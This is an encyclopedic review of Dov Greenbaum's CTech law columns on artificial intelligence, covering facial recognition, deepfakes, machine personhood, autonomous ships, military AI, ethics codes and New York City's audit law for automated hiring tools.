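# Dov Greenbaum's Calcalist and CTech columns on artificial intelligence

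## The author and the columns

Dov Greenbaum is a professor of law at Reichman University in Herzliya, Israel, and directs the university's Zvi Meitar Institute for Legal Implications of Emerging Technologies. Between October 2018 and January 2023, Greenbaum wrote at least 101 opinion columns for CTech, the English-language technology edition of the Israeli business daily Calcalist. In most of them, Greenbaum considers how existing law would deal with a new technology. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main subject of about one in six. The others cover genetics, privacy, space, sport and the metaverse, shared virtual worlds that people enter through a screen or a headset.

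Greenbaum trained in both biology and law. Reichman University's Hebrew biography lists a doctorate from Yale in genetics and bioinformatics (the use of computing and statistics on biological data), a law degree from Berkeley, and patent work at the Israeli firm Reinhold Cohn before the appointment to the institute. *Prof. Dov Greenbaum*, a profile on the website of the Israeli conference Cyber Week, adds work as a litigator in Silicon Valley, a licence to practise before the US Patent and Trademark Office and a professional certificate in information privacy. An author's note from the Dutch bookseller Donner places the professorship at the university's Harry Radzyner Law School and mentions a research affiliation with Yale's department of molecular biophysics and biochemistry. The columns fit this background fairly closely, as Greenbaum often writes about patents, copyright and personal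 data.

Greenbaum's interest in AI predates the column. The 2017 articles on the university's list include one, written with Sharon Nakar, on facial recognition and the loss of privacy. Another, *Danger Will Robinson?*, written with four co-authors, reports an experiment on AI in legal practice and takes its title from a catchphrase in the television series *Lost in Space*. A third recommends the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* for teaching intellectual property law. Greenbaum also draws on popular culture in his CTech columns.

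Writing for newspapers is also part of the Zvi Meitar Institute's purpose. The institute plans to draft model statutes and amicus briefs (arguments that an outsider submits to a court), publish scholarship, teach undergraduates and reach the general public, including through newspaper opinion pages. Its stated aim is to "effect some change that promotes judicious innovation". This is mild advocacy for both new technology and rules to govern it, which is useful context for columns whose credit line carries the institute's name.

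Greenbaum was still the institute's director in 2026. The University of Toronto's *Looking Ahead* (2026), a notice for his lunchtime talk on neurotechnology on 5 March, introduces him by that title. The institute has also kept AI on its programme. *Shaping AI’s Future*, an article in Reichman University's magazine, describes two sold-out conferences the institute held one December. The institute ran the first with the AI policy centre of Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology. It ran the second with the Tel Aviv district of the Israel Bar Association, for practising lawyers.

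### The run of columns

The earliest column on CTech's lists is about crowdfunding and dates from 5 October 2018. By the following summer the column was weekly. One page of CTech's index lists twenty columns from 9 August to 27 December 2019, a period with twenty-one Fridays. CTech filed another column from that period, on Uber and dated 20 September, elsewhere. Including it, there is a column for every week, usually published on the Friday but sometimes a few days later to coincide with an election or the eve of Yom Kippur.

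Another page of the index also lists twenty columns, but these span more than two years, from 4 January 2021 to 22 January 2023. Judging by titles and summaries, four columns on each page are mainly about AI, or five on the later page if one counts a piece about turning law into computer code. The other subjects differ. In late 2019 Greenbaum wrote about smart televisions, electric scooters, DNA and carpool lanes, while the later page has four columns on outer space, three on the metaverse and two on fashion.

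Putting CTech's various lists together gives these totals:

| Year | Columns | Mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (from October) | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 |
| 2020 | 31 | 4 |
| 2021 | 11 | 3 |
| 2022 | 12 | 1 |
| 2023 (January only) | 2 | 1 |

The right-hand column involves some judgement. The eight for 2019 include three from January to March, on autonomous boats, legal personhood and facial recognition. A stricter reader might leave out two of the four for 2020, one on smart speakers as counsellors for students and one on the phone-tracking system that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, used to send people into quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic.

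All the totals are minimums, because CTech has been careless with its tags. The Uber column and one on genetic testing from October 2018 are under a separate tag with a stray quotation mark after the surname. Two columns from late 2022, one of them about ChatGPT, have the byline "Dov Geenbaum", and one from May 2022 has "Don Greenbaum". The author's index also omits five of the eleven columns from 2021. Four of these appear only on CTech's general opinion page for the autumn, and the fifth, on Israel's agreement to share vaccination data with Pfizer, appears only on the opinion page for January.

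Some gaps in the record also remain unfilled. CTech's lists show two columns for the first three and a half months of 2020, when a weekly schedule would have produced about fifteen. The columns are weekly again by 17 April. The lists show none between 19 January and 14 October 2021, then eight in two months. Greenbaum may have taken a break, or CTech may have published columns that its index doesn't include.

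It is also uncertain when the series ended. The latest column on any of the lists, about software that copies voices, is from 22 January 2023. It was still at the top of CTech's index in mid-2025. The index shows twenty columns per page, so a new entry would have pushed the oldest column on the first page to the second, but in early 2026 the second page still began where the first had left off. This is decent evidence that CTech added nothing under the author's tag for three years, but much weaker evidence that Greenbaum wrote nothing, because the tag missed many columns in 2021. It is also unclear whether Calcalist ever ran any of the columns in Hebrew.

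Greenbaum has six pieces on the autumn 2021 opinion page, and most of the others are by investors and executives writing about board meetings, thematic investing or financial technology. This suggests that his readers build and buy technology and want to know where the legal trouble is. He sometimes addresses them directly. In a September 2022 column on patents in orbit, he advises anyone worried about infringement suits over AI-based space technology to "maybe consider developing and launching it from Israel".

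### How Greenbaum builds a column

A typical column starts with something in the week's news, discusses the law that might apply, brings in a film or a Jewish holiday, and ends with a suggestion. Greenbaum often uses the calendar to introduce a topic. Passover cleaning leads to robot vacuum cleaners and surveillance, and Shavuot, a festival when many Jews eat cheesecake, leads to edible insects. He calls Bitcoin's twelfth birthday its bat mitzvah, the ceremony for a Jewish girl who turns twelve. *How Covid-19 Can Save the World's Bee Population* (Greenbaum, 2020) moves from giant hornets that kill honeybees to gene editing.

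*Unmasking the potential and risks of facial recognition technologies* (Greenbaum, 2020), a column from July 2020, is a good example of the method and its weak points. It starts with the news that Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had just cut back their work on facial recognition during that summer's civil rights protests. It then turns to the law, where it helps to distinguish three kinds of rule that recur in the columns.

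Greenbaum mentions a federal bill, which Congress did not pass, to suspend federal law enforcement's use of facial recognition. He also mentions outright bans on police use in Oakland, San Francisco and Boston.

Case law is the body of rules that judges build up by deciding disputes, since later courts follow or distinguish the earlier decisions. It matters most where a statute is silent or vague. *Makeup artists can teach an AI a thing or two* (Greenbaum, 2020) gives an example. US copyright law protects only works fixed in a tangible medium, and the statute does not settle whether human skin is one. When a makeup artist sued a cosmetics company over a photograph of a painted face, an appeals court declined to decide the point. Lower courts had been willing to treat skin as a medium, and a New York court had just accepted that a tattooist was the author of tattoos on basketball players,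 though it found that a video game showing them did not infringe. A lawyer asked about a new kind of work has to reason from limited rulings like these, as Greenbaum does in the column for works that an AI helps to make.

Soft law covers guidelines, principles and standards that no court enforces directly. Amazon's promise to stop supplying facial recognition to the police for a year is similar, because the company set the terms and, as Greenbaum points out, left itself room to keep selling to federal agents. An organisation's internal rules can be just as soft in practice. Detroit's police procedure did not allow officers to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, but they arrested Robert Williams for jewellery theft, reportedly because software had matched a pixelated video still to a photograph in a database. They arrested him on the lawn in front of his family and held him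 for more than a day.

Greenbaum explains why such matches go wrong by describing how the software is made. Facial recognition relies on machine learning. Engineers give a program many photographs, called the training data, together with the right answers, rather than writing rules for telling faces apart. An automatic procedure gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers are mostly right. The finished program then applies the patterns that worked on those photographs to new faces.

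The program gets good at what its examples contain. If most of the photographs show white men, as Greenbaum says much of the training data did, mistakes on other faces count for little during training, so the procedure does little to correct them. The resulting software produces more false positives for people of colour (it matches a face to the wrong person) and more false negatives (it fails to find the right one). Greenbaum says it serves Native Americans and black and brown women worst. This can happen without a prejudiced engineer, which is partly why it is hard to address under laws that look for an intention to discriminate.

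Greenbaum argues that a good defence lawyer can challenge a shaky match in court but an overworked public defender may not, so errors fall hardest on poor defendants. He adds that the police over-trust a match even where the software works, and that every new forensic technique has drawn similar complaints. These are the best paragraphs in the column because they show how a technical fact affects defendants in court, in a few sentences that a businessperson can follow. Greenbaum supports the column with hyperlinks to the American Civil Liberties Union on the Williams arrest, the US standards agency NIST on accuracy, and a British tabloid for a joke about the Loch Ness Monster.

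The second half is less tightly argued. Greenbaum suggests that the pandemic might give the technology a less controversial use, checking whether people wear masks, and cites three Supreme Court cases, from 1847 to May 2020, for the states' broad powers over public health. One of them is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the court upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination. That case is a reasonable precedent for ordering people to wear masks, but a much weaker one for scanning their faces to see whether they comply, which raises a privacy question the court did not have to consider.

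Greenbaum closes with an analogy to official advice on masks, which had reversed within months. He thinks such reversals erode trust in science, and suggests that if society turns against facial recognition too fast, "we may find it hard to go back to this promising technology" once it improves. The comparison doesn't really hold. Advice on masks changed because researchers learned more about how the virus spreads. Better data could likewise fix the software's errors on darker faces, but Greenbaum has just said that the police might misuse a perfectly accurate system, and that many people dread a network of cameras that is always looking for them. Greater accuracy makes that second fear worse. The federal bill and Amazon's pause were also both temporary, so they already allowed for the return to the technology that Greenbaum wanted to protect.

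## 2019–2020: deepfakes, machine error, autonomous ships and war

Before the CTech columns began, Greenbaum gave a lecture on who is to blame when a robot hurts someone, a question that runs through many of the columns. The Israeli science site Hayadan reported the lecture and introduced him as the director of the Zvi Meitar Institute. The owner and the programmer are the obvious candidates, but a robot that learns may do something that neither of them chose. Greenbaum pointed out that people are already responsible, to different degrees, for their pets, children and employees, and asked which of these an AI system most resembles. The comparison affects liability because in many legal systems an employer must pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, while a parent usually pays only for careless supervision. Greenbaum left the question open in the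 lecture and mostly does so in the 2019 columns.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a video, picture or recording in which AI software makes a real person seem to say or do something they didn't. Greenbaum wrote two columns about deepfakes in 2019. *Fake Pictures Are Worth Much More Than a Thousand Words* (Greenbaum, 2019), from January, starts with a clip that the White House released as evidence that the CNN reporter Jim Acosta had assaulted an intern. Critics said the clip was doctored, and the White House admitted only to speeding it up. *Deepfakes Are Good for More Than Just Manipulating Voters* (Greenbaum, 2019) appeared on 17 September, the day of Israel's general election. Zao, an app that puts users' faces into film scenes, had just become the most downloaded free app in China.

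In January, Greenbaum worries about deepfakes of a politician saying something inflammatory, a tycoon saying something that moves a market, a private citizen committing a crime, and an official announcing an attack or a pandemic. In September he adds two slower harms. Fake news can plant false memories, so a forger could start long before an election, while voters are less suspicious. And once people know that anyone can fake a video, a politician caught misbehaving on a real one can dismiss it as a forgery, which is known as the liar's dividend. Greenbaum had already warned of the same problem in court, where a party might cast doubt on a genuine recording without having to prove it false.

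Greenbaum lists fewer legitimate uses than the September title suggests. In January, he mentions satire, parody, "good clean fun" and disguising people who want to stay anonymous. His main example in September is an advertisement in which a celebrity speaks to each viewer personally. This is an awkward choice, because a few paragraphs earlier he complains that Zao's original terms let the company use its customers' faces for marketing. The difference would have to be consent, which he doesn't discuss.

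He was also uneasy about a contest Facebook was funding to build deepfake detectors, which the company planned to train on expert deepfakes of its own. There was good technical reason for this, because many deepfakes of the time came from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces forgeries, a second tries to spot them, and each improves against the other. A better detector can therefore help to train a better forger. In January, Greenbaum had suggested watching for odd blinks, since the photographs in the training data rarely show people with their eyes closed, but he expected forgers to fix that. He preferred invisible watermarks in official and network broadcasts, and perhaps criminal penalties for malicious fakes, with an exception for parody.

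His best question is whether deepfakes are really the problem, when an ordinary photograph shown out of context (a "cheap fake") can mislead people just as well. The Acosta clip supports his doubt, because speeding up a video doesn't require AI. So does a later column, *Will AI Ever Win a Golden Globe?* (Greenbaum, 2020), which describes Facebook's new ban on deepfakes that did not cover videos edited only to drop or reorder words. In January 2025, CTech summarised studies finding that AI-generated disinformation had little effect on the major elections of 2024. But Greenbaum ends the September column by calling deepfakes "one of the few proven ways" to change people's minds. He gives no evidence for this, and the false-memory research he cites is about fake news in general.

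The columns don't show whether existing law can cope. In September, Greenbaum asks what lawmakers should regulate but doesn't answer. In January, he goes further and names claims that a victim could already bring: misuse of their likeness, copyright infringement, defamation or intentional infliction of emotional distress. He doesn't work through any of them, and they fit badly in the case that seems to worry him most, a fake of a candidate shortly before a vote. The copyright in the source footage usually belongs to whoever filmed it, and claims over likeness are strongest against someone selling a product.

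Defamation law is more promising, and courts have adapted it to social media. Greenbaum reports that Israel's Supreme Court distinguished between liking a defamatory post and sharing it, which can count as publishing it. But a defamation suit can take years and usually ends in damages, and the deceived voters have no claim. Greenbaum shows that a victim might get some compensation, but not that the law can protect an election.

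A dispute in Israel's 2026 campaign illustrates the gap. Finance minister Bezalel Smotrich posted an AI-generated video of the opposition politician Gadi Eisenkot with the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and Mansour Abbas, who leads an Arab party in Israel. According to Walla's *ועדת הבחירות נגד סמוטריץ'* (2026), Justice Noam Sohlberg, who chairs the Central Elections Committee, found that the event had never happened and that the video could mislead voters about a political link that did not exist. He held that the video's AI label was not enough, and ordered Smotrich and his party to remove the video from all their accounts immediately. Israel National News' *Precedential ruling against AI election ads* (2026) calls the order a precedent in its headline. The order gave Eisenkot a remedy during the campaign, through a route that Greenbaum does not mention in either column.

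Israel now also has disclosure rules. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*, they cover campaign material first published on or after 26 July 2026 that was made with AI, or substantially altered by digital means, in a way that could mislead the public. A Jerusalem Post editorial, *Israel must enforce its new election rules*, urged the authorities to apply them. California acted much sooner. INSS's *דיפ פייק ואתגרים לביטחון הלאומי* (2022), a memorandum from an Israeli security think tank, records that the state's governor signed a law in October 2019, within weeks of the September column. For the 60 days before an election, the law banned manipulated videos meant to damage a candidate and deceive voters. The first US federal law on deepfakes followed that December, but it dealt with assessing foreign capabilities and rewarding people who build detection tools.

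### Machine error and legal personhood

*To Err Is (Not Necessarily) Human* (Greenbaum, 2019) came out on 8 October, the eve of Yom Kippur, in the week that Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* turned forty. The novel features a depressed robot, and Greenbaum describes real machines with human failings. Engineers built in some of these failings on purpose. Google's telephone assistant Duplex hesitated and paused like a person, which unsettled people enough that Google decided it should announce itself as a machine. Tesla had an aggressive driving mode called Mad Max. Carmakers want some aggression because a car that always gives way can get stranded at a stop sign. Other failings were accidental. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from other people's tweets and quickly became racist and homophobic.

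Greenbaum moves from these examples to legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. He thinks that the more human-like machines become, the more likely we are to consider granting them personhood, and that their bad traits may even speed this up. He puts "human-like, erroneous, and legally endowed AI" at least a decade away. The examples don't really support the move to personhood. Tesla's engineers chose to make the car aggressive, which is a good reason to hold Tesla, rather than the car, responsible for a crash.

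An earlier column, *Can a Golem Have a Birthday and Other Questions of Legal Personhood* (Greenbaum, 2019), from March, gives a better account of how non-humans become legal persons. Its title refers to the artificial man of Jewish legend. Greenbaum observes that legal systems have given non-humans limited rights mostly for economic efficiency. Companies, for example, can sign contracts, own property and be held responsible for breaking the law. Resemblance to humans has mattered much less. New York's highest court refused in 2018 to free captive chimpanzees, and another US court refused a macaque the copyright in its selfie. If that pattern holds, a machine's personality should matter less than whether businesses find it useful to treat the machine as a party to a deal.

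The March column also covers a European Parliament committee's proposal to give autonomous machines "electronic personhood", mainly to settle who pays when one causes harm, and probably with compulsory insurance. Opponents replied that this would let manufacturers escape responsibility for what they built, and the European Commission decided against it. Greenbaum has some sympathy for the idea, since it can be hard to trace an opaque program's behaviour back to a person. But machines can be insured without personhood, as cars are.

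He also argues that if an AI cannot commit a crime, prosecutors may struggle to convict the humans who helped it. Criminal law can already hold someone responsible for deliberately using the machine, just as an adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft, although the child is not. The case from the lecture is harder because nobody intended the harm. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive has since put more of the burden on manufacturers. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects.

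### Ships without a crew

*Sail Ahoy, HAL* (Greenbaum, 2019), published on 18 October, answers IBM's announcement that it would send a crewless boat named after the *Mayflower* across the Atlantic in September 2020. (A mechanical fault ended a first attempt in 2021, and the boat reached North America in June 2022.)

Greenbaum's most interesting argument for autonomous ships is environmental. A crewed cargo ship has its bridge and cabins in a tall block at the stern, and it takes on seawater as ballast to balance the weight. When it dumps the water in another port, it also releases plants, animals and bacteria from the first one, which sometimes seriously harm local ecosystems and human health. A ship without a crew doesn't need the block, so its builder can distribute the weight better and reduce the ballast. It also produces no sewage and needs no air conditioning. Greenbaum adds a Finnish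 estimate that cleaner fuel could prevent 570,000 premature deaths in five years, but crewed ships can burn cleaner fuel too.

The safety argument is weaker. Greenbaum says that human error causes numerous accidents and hundreds of deaths at sea each year, and that crewless boats will minimise these numbers. Such boats have no crew to endanger, but sailors on other vessels are safer only if the software makes fewer mistakes than people do, and he had published a column on machine error ten days earlier. He also thinks pirates would lose interest in a ship with insured cargo and no hostages. But insurance only moves the loss to someone else, and in January, in *Now That Autonomous Vehicles Are a Reality, Are Autonomous Boats Next?* (Greenbaum, 2019), he had put the goods lost to piracy at more than a billion dollars and warned that pirates might hijack a crewless ship by hacking it.

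Greenbaum's October column is clearly stronger on the law than his January one. In January, he wrote that there were no regulations for designing or building autonomous boats and no standards for operating them. In October, he identified a more specific problem, that existing rules assume people are on board. The international collision regulations of 1972 and a 1978 convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping require a properly manned ship, with lookouts and a master in charge. An owner who sends a ship out without them may break international law and fail to qualify for insurance. Greenbaum sees some room for autonomous ships under these rules, because countries differ on what "properly manned" means and many other duties concern the condition of the ship itself.

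Greenbaum identifies a real gap in the law but doesn't suggest how to fill it. He never says who pays if the ship hits another one. On a crewed ship, the owner is generally liable for the negligence of the master and crew, much as other employers are for their workers. Without a crew, the injured party has to find negligence in the owner's maintenance, the supervision from shore, or the work of the company that wrote the navigation software. The owner, supervisor and software company may all be in different countries. Enforcement is also harder because, as Greenbaum noted in January, the authorities have nobody to detain or to let inspectors aboard. A rule that the owner pays regardless of fault would solve much of this, but legislators would have to adopt it.

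### AI in warfare

Greenbaum's last column on AI that year, *AI, War, and Hanukkah* (Greenbaum, 2019), appeared on 27 December, after a cyberattack on the city of New Orleans. He calls AI one of the biggest revolutions in military affairs since the atomic weapon. As with nuclear arms, rival powers are racing to build it and campaigners want to restrict or ban it. He thinks this race may be worse than the nuclear one. In the Cold War, neither side dared to strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. AI could weaken that deterrent by making a first strike less risky and helping the attacker block retaliation.

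The comparison does not hold when he turns to regulation. Civilian companies now lead in developing AI, and armies follow. AI also has no accepted legal definition and covers everything from food supplies and the sorting of intelligence to weapons that choose their own targets. Greenbaum concludes that workable international rules are difficult, "if not unlikely in the coming decades".

That seems too pessimistic, partly because Greenbaum himself distinguishes autonomy from AI. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships at close range, acts on its own but doesn't necessarily use AI, while an AI program that only advises a soldier isn't autonomous. A treaty could therefore regulate weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, whatever their software, without defining AI. Greenbaum is right that no law expressly prohibited such weapons when he wrote, but he doesn't mention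 the general law of war, which already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon. The difficulty lies in applying that law, because it is hard to say whether a machine can reliably comply with it.

Many people want a human "in the loop" for each decision to kill. Greenbaum has doubts, because the loop gets crowded as decisions go up the chain of command, communications with headquarters may fail, and machines don't get tired. He also thinks AI could spare civilians by sorting intelligence faster and aiming more precisely. But he warns that fast machines may push leaders into fighting before they have had time to hold back, that bad data can corrupt a decision, and that nobody may be able to explain the decision afterwards. The crowding he describes could be reduced by shortening the chain of command, so it is hardly a reason to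 remove the last person from it.

He also leaves out his own argument from the lecture. According to Hayadan, Greenbaum said of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, that people were still needed in the loop "because otherwise who is responsible?" Speed and stamina don't settle who is responsible when no one decided to fire. A court then has to look further back, to the commander who deployed the weapon or the engineers who built it, and Greenbaum doesn't explain in the column how to choose between them.

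### The columns of 2020

In 2020 Greenbaum wrote less about war and autonomous ships and more about who owns an AI's output and what AI may find out about people. In January he reported that the European Patent Office had refused applications naming an AI called DABUS as the inventor, because an inventor must be human. He thought it was unclear whether an AI could be an author.

In the June column on makeup and video games, Greenbaum suggests that a games studio might get around this and own an AI's work by treating the AI as an employee, since US copyright law treats an employer as the author of what employees create in their jobs. He supports this by noting that labour laws already cover working animals, but those laws regulate how people treat the animals and don't make them employees. He acknowledges that if the copyright rule only transfers rights the employee would otherwise have held,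 an AI has nothing to transfer. In 2025, a US appeals court rejected an argument based on the same rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

*Hey Siri, I'm feeling down* (Greenbaum, 2020), from July, considers whether universities could use smart speakers in dormitories to detect students in distress. Certain words would trigger a recording, a professional would hear it without being told the student's name, and the university would identify the student only if the risk looked real. Greenbaum covers consent, the US law on student records, and signs to warn visitors, which might stigmatise whoever lives in the room. Students' families already sue universities for failing to prevent suicides, and his sharpest point is that a university that had recorded a warning and overlooked it would be easier to sue than one that had never listened. The proposed anonymity is weak, since a voice can identify its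 owner, especially on a small campus.

In September, Greenbaum returned to the phone-tracking system that Israel used to order people into quarantine. *The algorithm behind the Jewish High Holidays* (Greenbaum, 2020) compares it with Rosh HaShanah, the Jewish New Year, when according to tradition God reviews each person's merits and faults and decides their fate for the year. Greenbaum uses the joke to make the legal point that someone the Shin Bet had wrongly placed near a Covid patient had a much harder time appealing than a believer, who can appeal against the heavenly judgment through charity, prayer and repentance.

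## 2021: ethics guidelines, hiring tools and law as code

In autumn 2021, Greenbaum published three columns within five weeks on how to turn principles into rules that people or machines will follow. In one he proposes writing the law as software, in another he compares codes of AI ethics, and in the third he responds to a New York City bill on software that screens job applicants. The bill has since taken effect, so the hiring column is one of the few that can be checked against later evidence.

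### Law as code

*The rule of law? More like the code of law* (Greenbaum, 2021), published on 21 October, opens with Fisher-Price's relaunch of its toy Chatter Telephone for adults, as a working handset for a smartphone, in the same week that Google released the far more complicated Pixel 6. Greenbaum sees the toy as part of a trend towards simplicity, which he thinks the law badly needs. He says that US federal regulations have grown by more than 300% since the 1970s. He also repeats a tweet that puts the EU's rules on selling cabbage at 26,911 words, compared with 66 for the Lord's Prayer, though he admits that the tweet exaggerates.

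His remedy is to rewrite legal rules as computer code. He distinguishes machine-readable law, the existing text in digital form, from machine-consumable law, which legislators would redesign so that a program could apply it. A self-driving car leaving New York City could then load the local traffic rules and start turning right on red. Tax software could take in new policies as legislators approved them. A start-up could run a planned product through the code to see whether it was legal, without waiting for a court case. Anyone could type their circumstances into a phone and get the law that applied to them.

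The car is the best of these examples because it can easily determine its location, the colour of the light and the direction of its next turn. Many legal disputes are about facts that are much harder to classify, as Greenbaum shows with his own counterexample. Uber persuaded regulators in many places to treat its drivers as contractors, and failed in others. If an app asked whether the driver was an employee, the user would have to settle the dispute before answering.

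He also concedes that legislators often write vague laws on purpose to leave room for judges, and that the vagueness can help a new technology. This undermines his claim that coded law could adapt automatically. Code can adapt to changes its authors planned for, such as by raising a tax threshold with inflation, but a judge can apply a word like "reasonable" to something nobody had thought of.

Greenbaum lists several decisions governments would face, including whether to translate the old laws or start again, and who is liable when the code gets the law wrong. He leaves the liability question open, and it may be the hardest. If an official app shows a turn as legal but the statute prohibits it, a court has to choose between the text the legislature passed and the code that everyone followed. If it chooses the code, the programmers have made law. A long regulation would also be just as complicated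 as a program, and fewer people could read it.

### Codes of ethics

A week later, *AI Ethics: Who will police the machines?* (Greenbaum, 2021) discussed soft law. A Chinese government committee had published ethical norms for AI on 25 September. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists six basic requirements, covering human welfare, fairness, privacy, human control, accountability and education in ethics. The requirement on control gives people the right to refuse an AI service, and to stop dealing with an AI or shut a system down at any time. Greenbaum takes this to mean that developers should build in ways to override or suspend their systems. He compares another rule, against using AI to endanger public safety or national security, to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

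He wonders whether anyone outside China will trust the norms, given how long the US government has distrusted Chinese technology companies. He doesn't mention a more basic problem, which is that the document, as CSET notes, did not specify any means of enforcement or punishment. It also gave the right to shut a system down to "humans" in general, though the person a system affects is often not the one able to shut it down.

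China has since added some enforcement. Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Merics told the South China Morning Post in 2021 that the country was opting for a "heavy-handed model", and she seems to have been right. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes trial measures that ten government agencies issued on 3 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies that work on AI must set up ethics committees, which normally have 30 days to approve a project, reject it or ask for changes. A committee must check, among other things, whether users can control the system and intervene in its basic operation, and it can later suspend or end a project it has approved. The riskiest projects also go to a panel of outside experts organised by the authorities, but organisations can still review all their other projects through their own committees.

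Greenbaum sees that weakness in Western companies. Around the same time, the World Economic Forum published a guide to teaching staff about fairness in AI. It proposed a chief AI ethics officer, who would design the training, track participation and handle ethical problems that others could not resolve. Greenbaum notes that people had recommended this kind of oversight for years, and he doubts that ethics teams do much good when ethics conflicts with a company's other goals. Google had recently fired two prominent ethics researchers, for reasons he calls suspect. Facebook was being criticized for ignoring or obscuring how its AI promoted misinformation.

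These good examples count against the Forum's proposal more than he acknowledges. Google's researchers needed some protection from being fired, not a course in AI ethics, and a chief ethics officer whom the company can dismiss needs that protection too. But Greenbaum then announces a short course that the Zvi Meitar Institute had developed with Microsoft, which he presents as the kind of education that both the Forum and China were asking for. Such a course may help employees notice a problem, but it won't help them if their employer doesn't want to hear about it.

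### Two statistics

Greenbaum takes some comfort from research on machines that can make moral judgements themselves. He reports that a University of Washington model called Delphi is about 92% accurate at this, while GPT-3, OpenAI's well-known language model of the time, manages only around 50%. Both numbers are in the original study, but they don't measure the same thing. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, tested the models in several ways:

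| Test | Delphi | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written judgements, marked by people | 92.1% | not given | 83.9% |
| Choosing between "bad" and "not bad" | 94.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% |
| Choosing between "good", "discretionary" and "bad" | 80.4% | 41.7% | 49.9% |

The 92% comes from the first row and the 50% from the second. The gap was about eight points when people marked both models' written judgements and GPT-3 had seen thirty examples. GPT-3's 52.3% is also lower than the 66.1% a program would get by always choosing the more common answer. This suggests that, without examples, GPT-3 had trouble with the test's format as well as its moral content.

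An answer counted as "accurate" if it matched people's judgements. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, many of them taken from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an outside study, describes the scores as results on an "in-domain" test, meaning that the questions were of the same kind as the training data. Delphi handled some changes of context well. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong. But it also rated eating meat a week out of date as more acceptable than eating meat three days out of date.

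Greenbaum ends the column by joking that not every institution adopting AI ethics needs to do so, because up to 40% of European companies that claim to use AI don't use it. The figure comes from *The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London investment firm MMC Ventures. Its researchers looked at 2,830 "purported AI startups" in thirteen countries and found evidence that AI was material to the business in 1,580 of them. They found no such evidence for the other 44%, a slightly larger share than Greenbaum's figure. But the study covered only start-ups, and a firm could use some AI without it being material to what it sold.

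The larger error is the word "claim". TechHQ's *40% of AI startups could be cashing in on hype* quotes David Kelnar, who wrote the report, describing the other firms as "companies that people assume and think are AI companies". Other people had often applied the label, although some firms had reason to encourage it, since it can bring a start-up 15 to 50% more funding, according to HEC Paris, a French business school. The joke also assumes that only companies that make AI need to think about its ethics, but a shop that buys software to sort job applications can still turn people down unfairly.

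### Hiring tools

*When AI goes too far* (Greenbaum, 2021) is about automated hiring software. It appeared on 25 November, two weeks after New York's city council had voted 38–4 for a bill that would require a bias audit before an employer used an automated hiring tool. Employers would also have to tell applicants about the tool. The bill was not yet certain to become law, because the mayor had not signed it and was about to leave office.

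His main example of bias is a recruitment tool at Amazon that allegedly preferred men because it had learned from mostly male résumés. He sums this up as "garbage in, garbage out". Such a tool is trained on past applicants' résumés and the company's decisions about them. If the company mostly hired men, anything more common on men's résumés can raise a score, even if it has nothing to do with the job. Deleting each applicant's sex doesn't solve the problem, because the name of a women's college or a men's sports team reveals it.

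Bias in hiring tools is harder to fix than the facial recognition errors Greenbaum described in 2020. More photographs of darker faces can help reduce those errors because every photograph has a right answer. A hiring program treats the company's past decisions as the right answers, so training it on more of them may only teach it the old preference more precisely. Greenbaum similarly argues that tools built for a single employer learn and recreate that employer's biases.

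He then turns to HireVue, whose software assesses applicants from video interviews and whose customers included Target, Ikea and Goldman Sachs. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue used facial recognition. Greenbaum thinks the dispute was largely semantic, since the company admitted to analysing facial expressions and movements. He's right that the label matters little to an applicant, but it matters more whether someone's expression during an interview predicts how well they would do the job. He mentions accuracy and validity only when listing what watchdog groups wanted HireVue to improve. The company had begun to drop the facial analysis by the time he wrote, and it welcomed the New York bill.

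The last third of the column is about law professors. Fred Shapiro, a librarian at Yale Law School, had just published a list of the most cited legal scholars. Greenbaum objects that the list ignores work outside law, so a scholar with thousands of citations in another field might not appear on it, and law schools may take such lists into account when they hire and promote. Greenbaum, who trained in biology as well as law, has a personal stake in this, which the column doesn't mention. This seeming digression is useful because it shows that Shapiro's list would be unfair to some people even if his counts were accurate, because of what he chose to count, and a bias audit can be unfair for the same reason.

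### What happened in New York

The bill became law in late 2021 as New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*. After two delays, the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use a tool covered by the law must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, which gives the women an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines on job discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a tool may be harming a group.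 New York's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how the scores are spread. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the twenty highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but an employer who interviews only the top twenty will interview no women.

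The audits also cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants can get excellent results.

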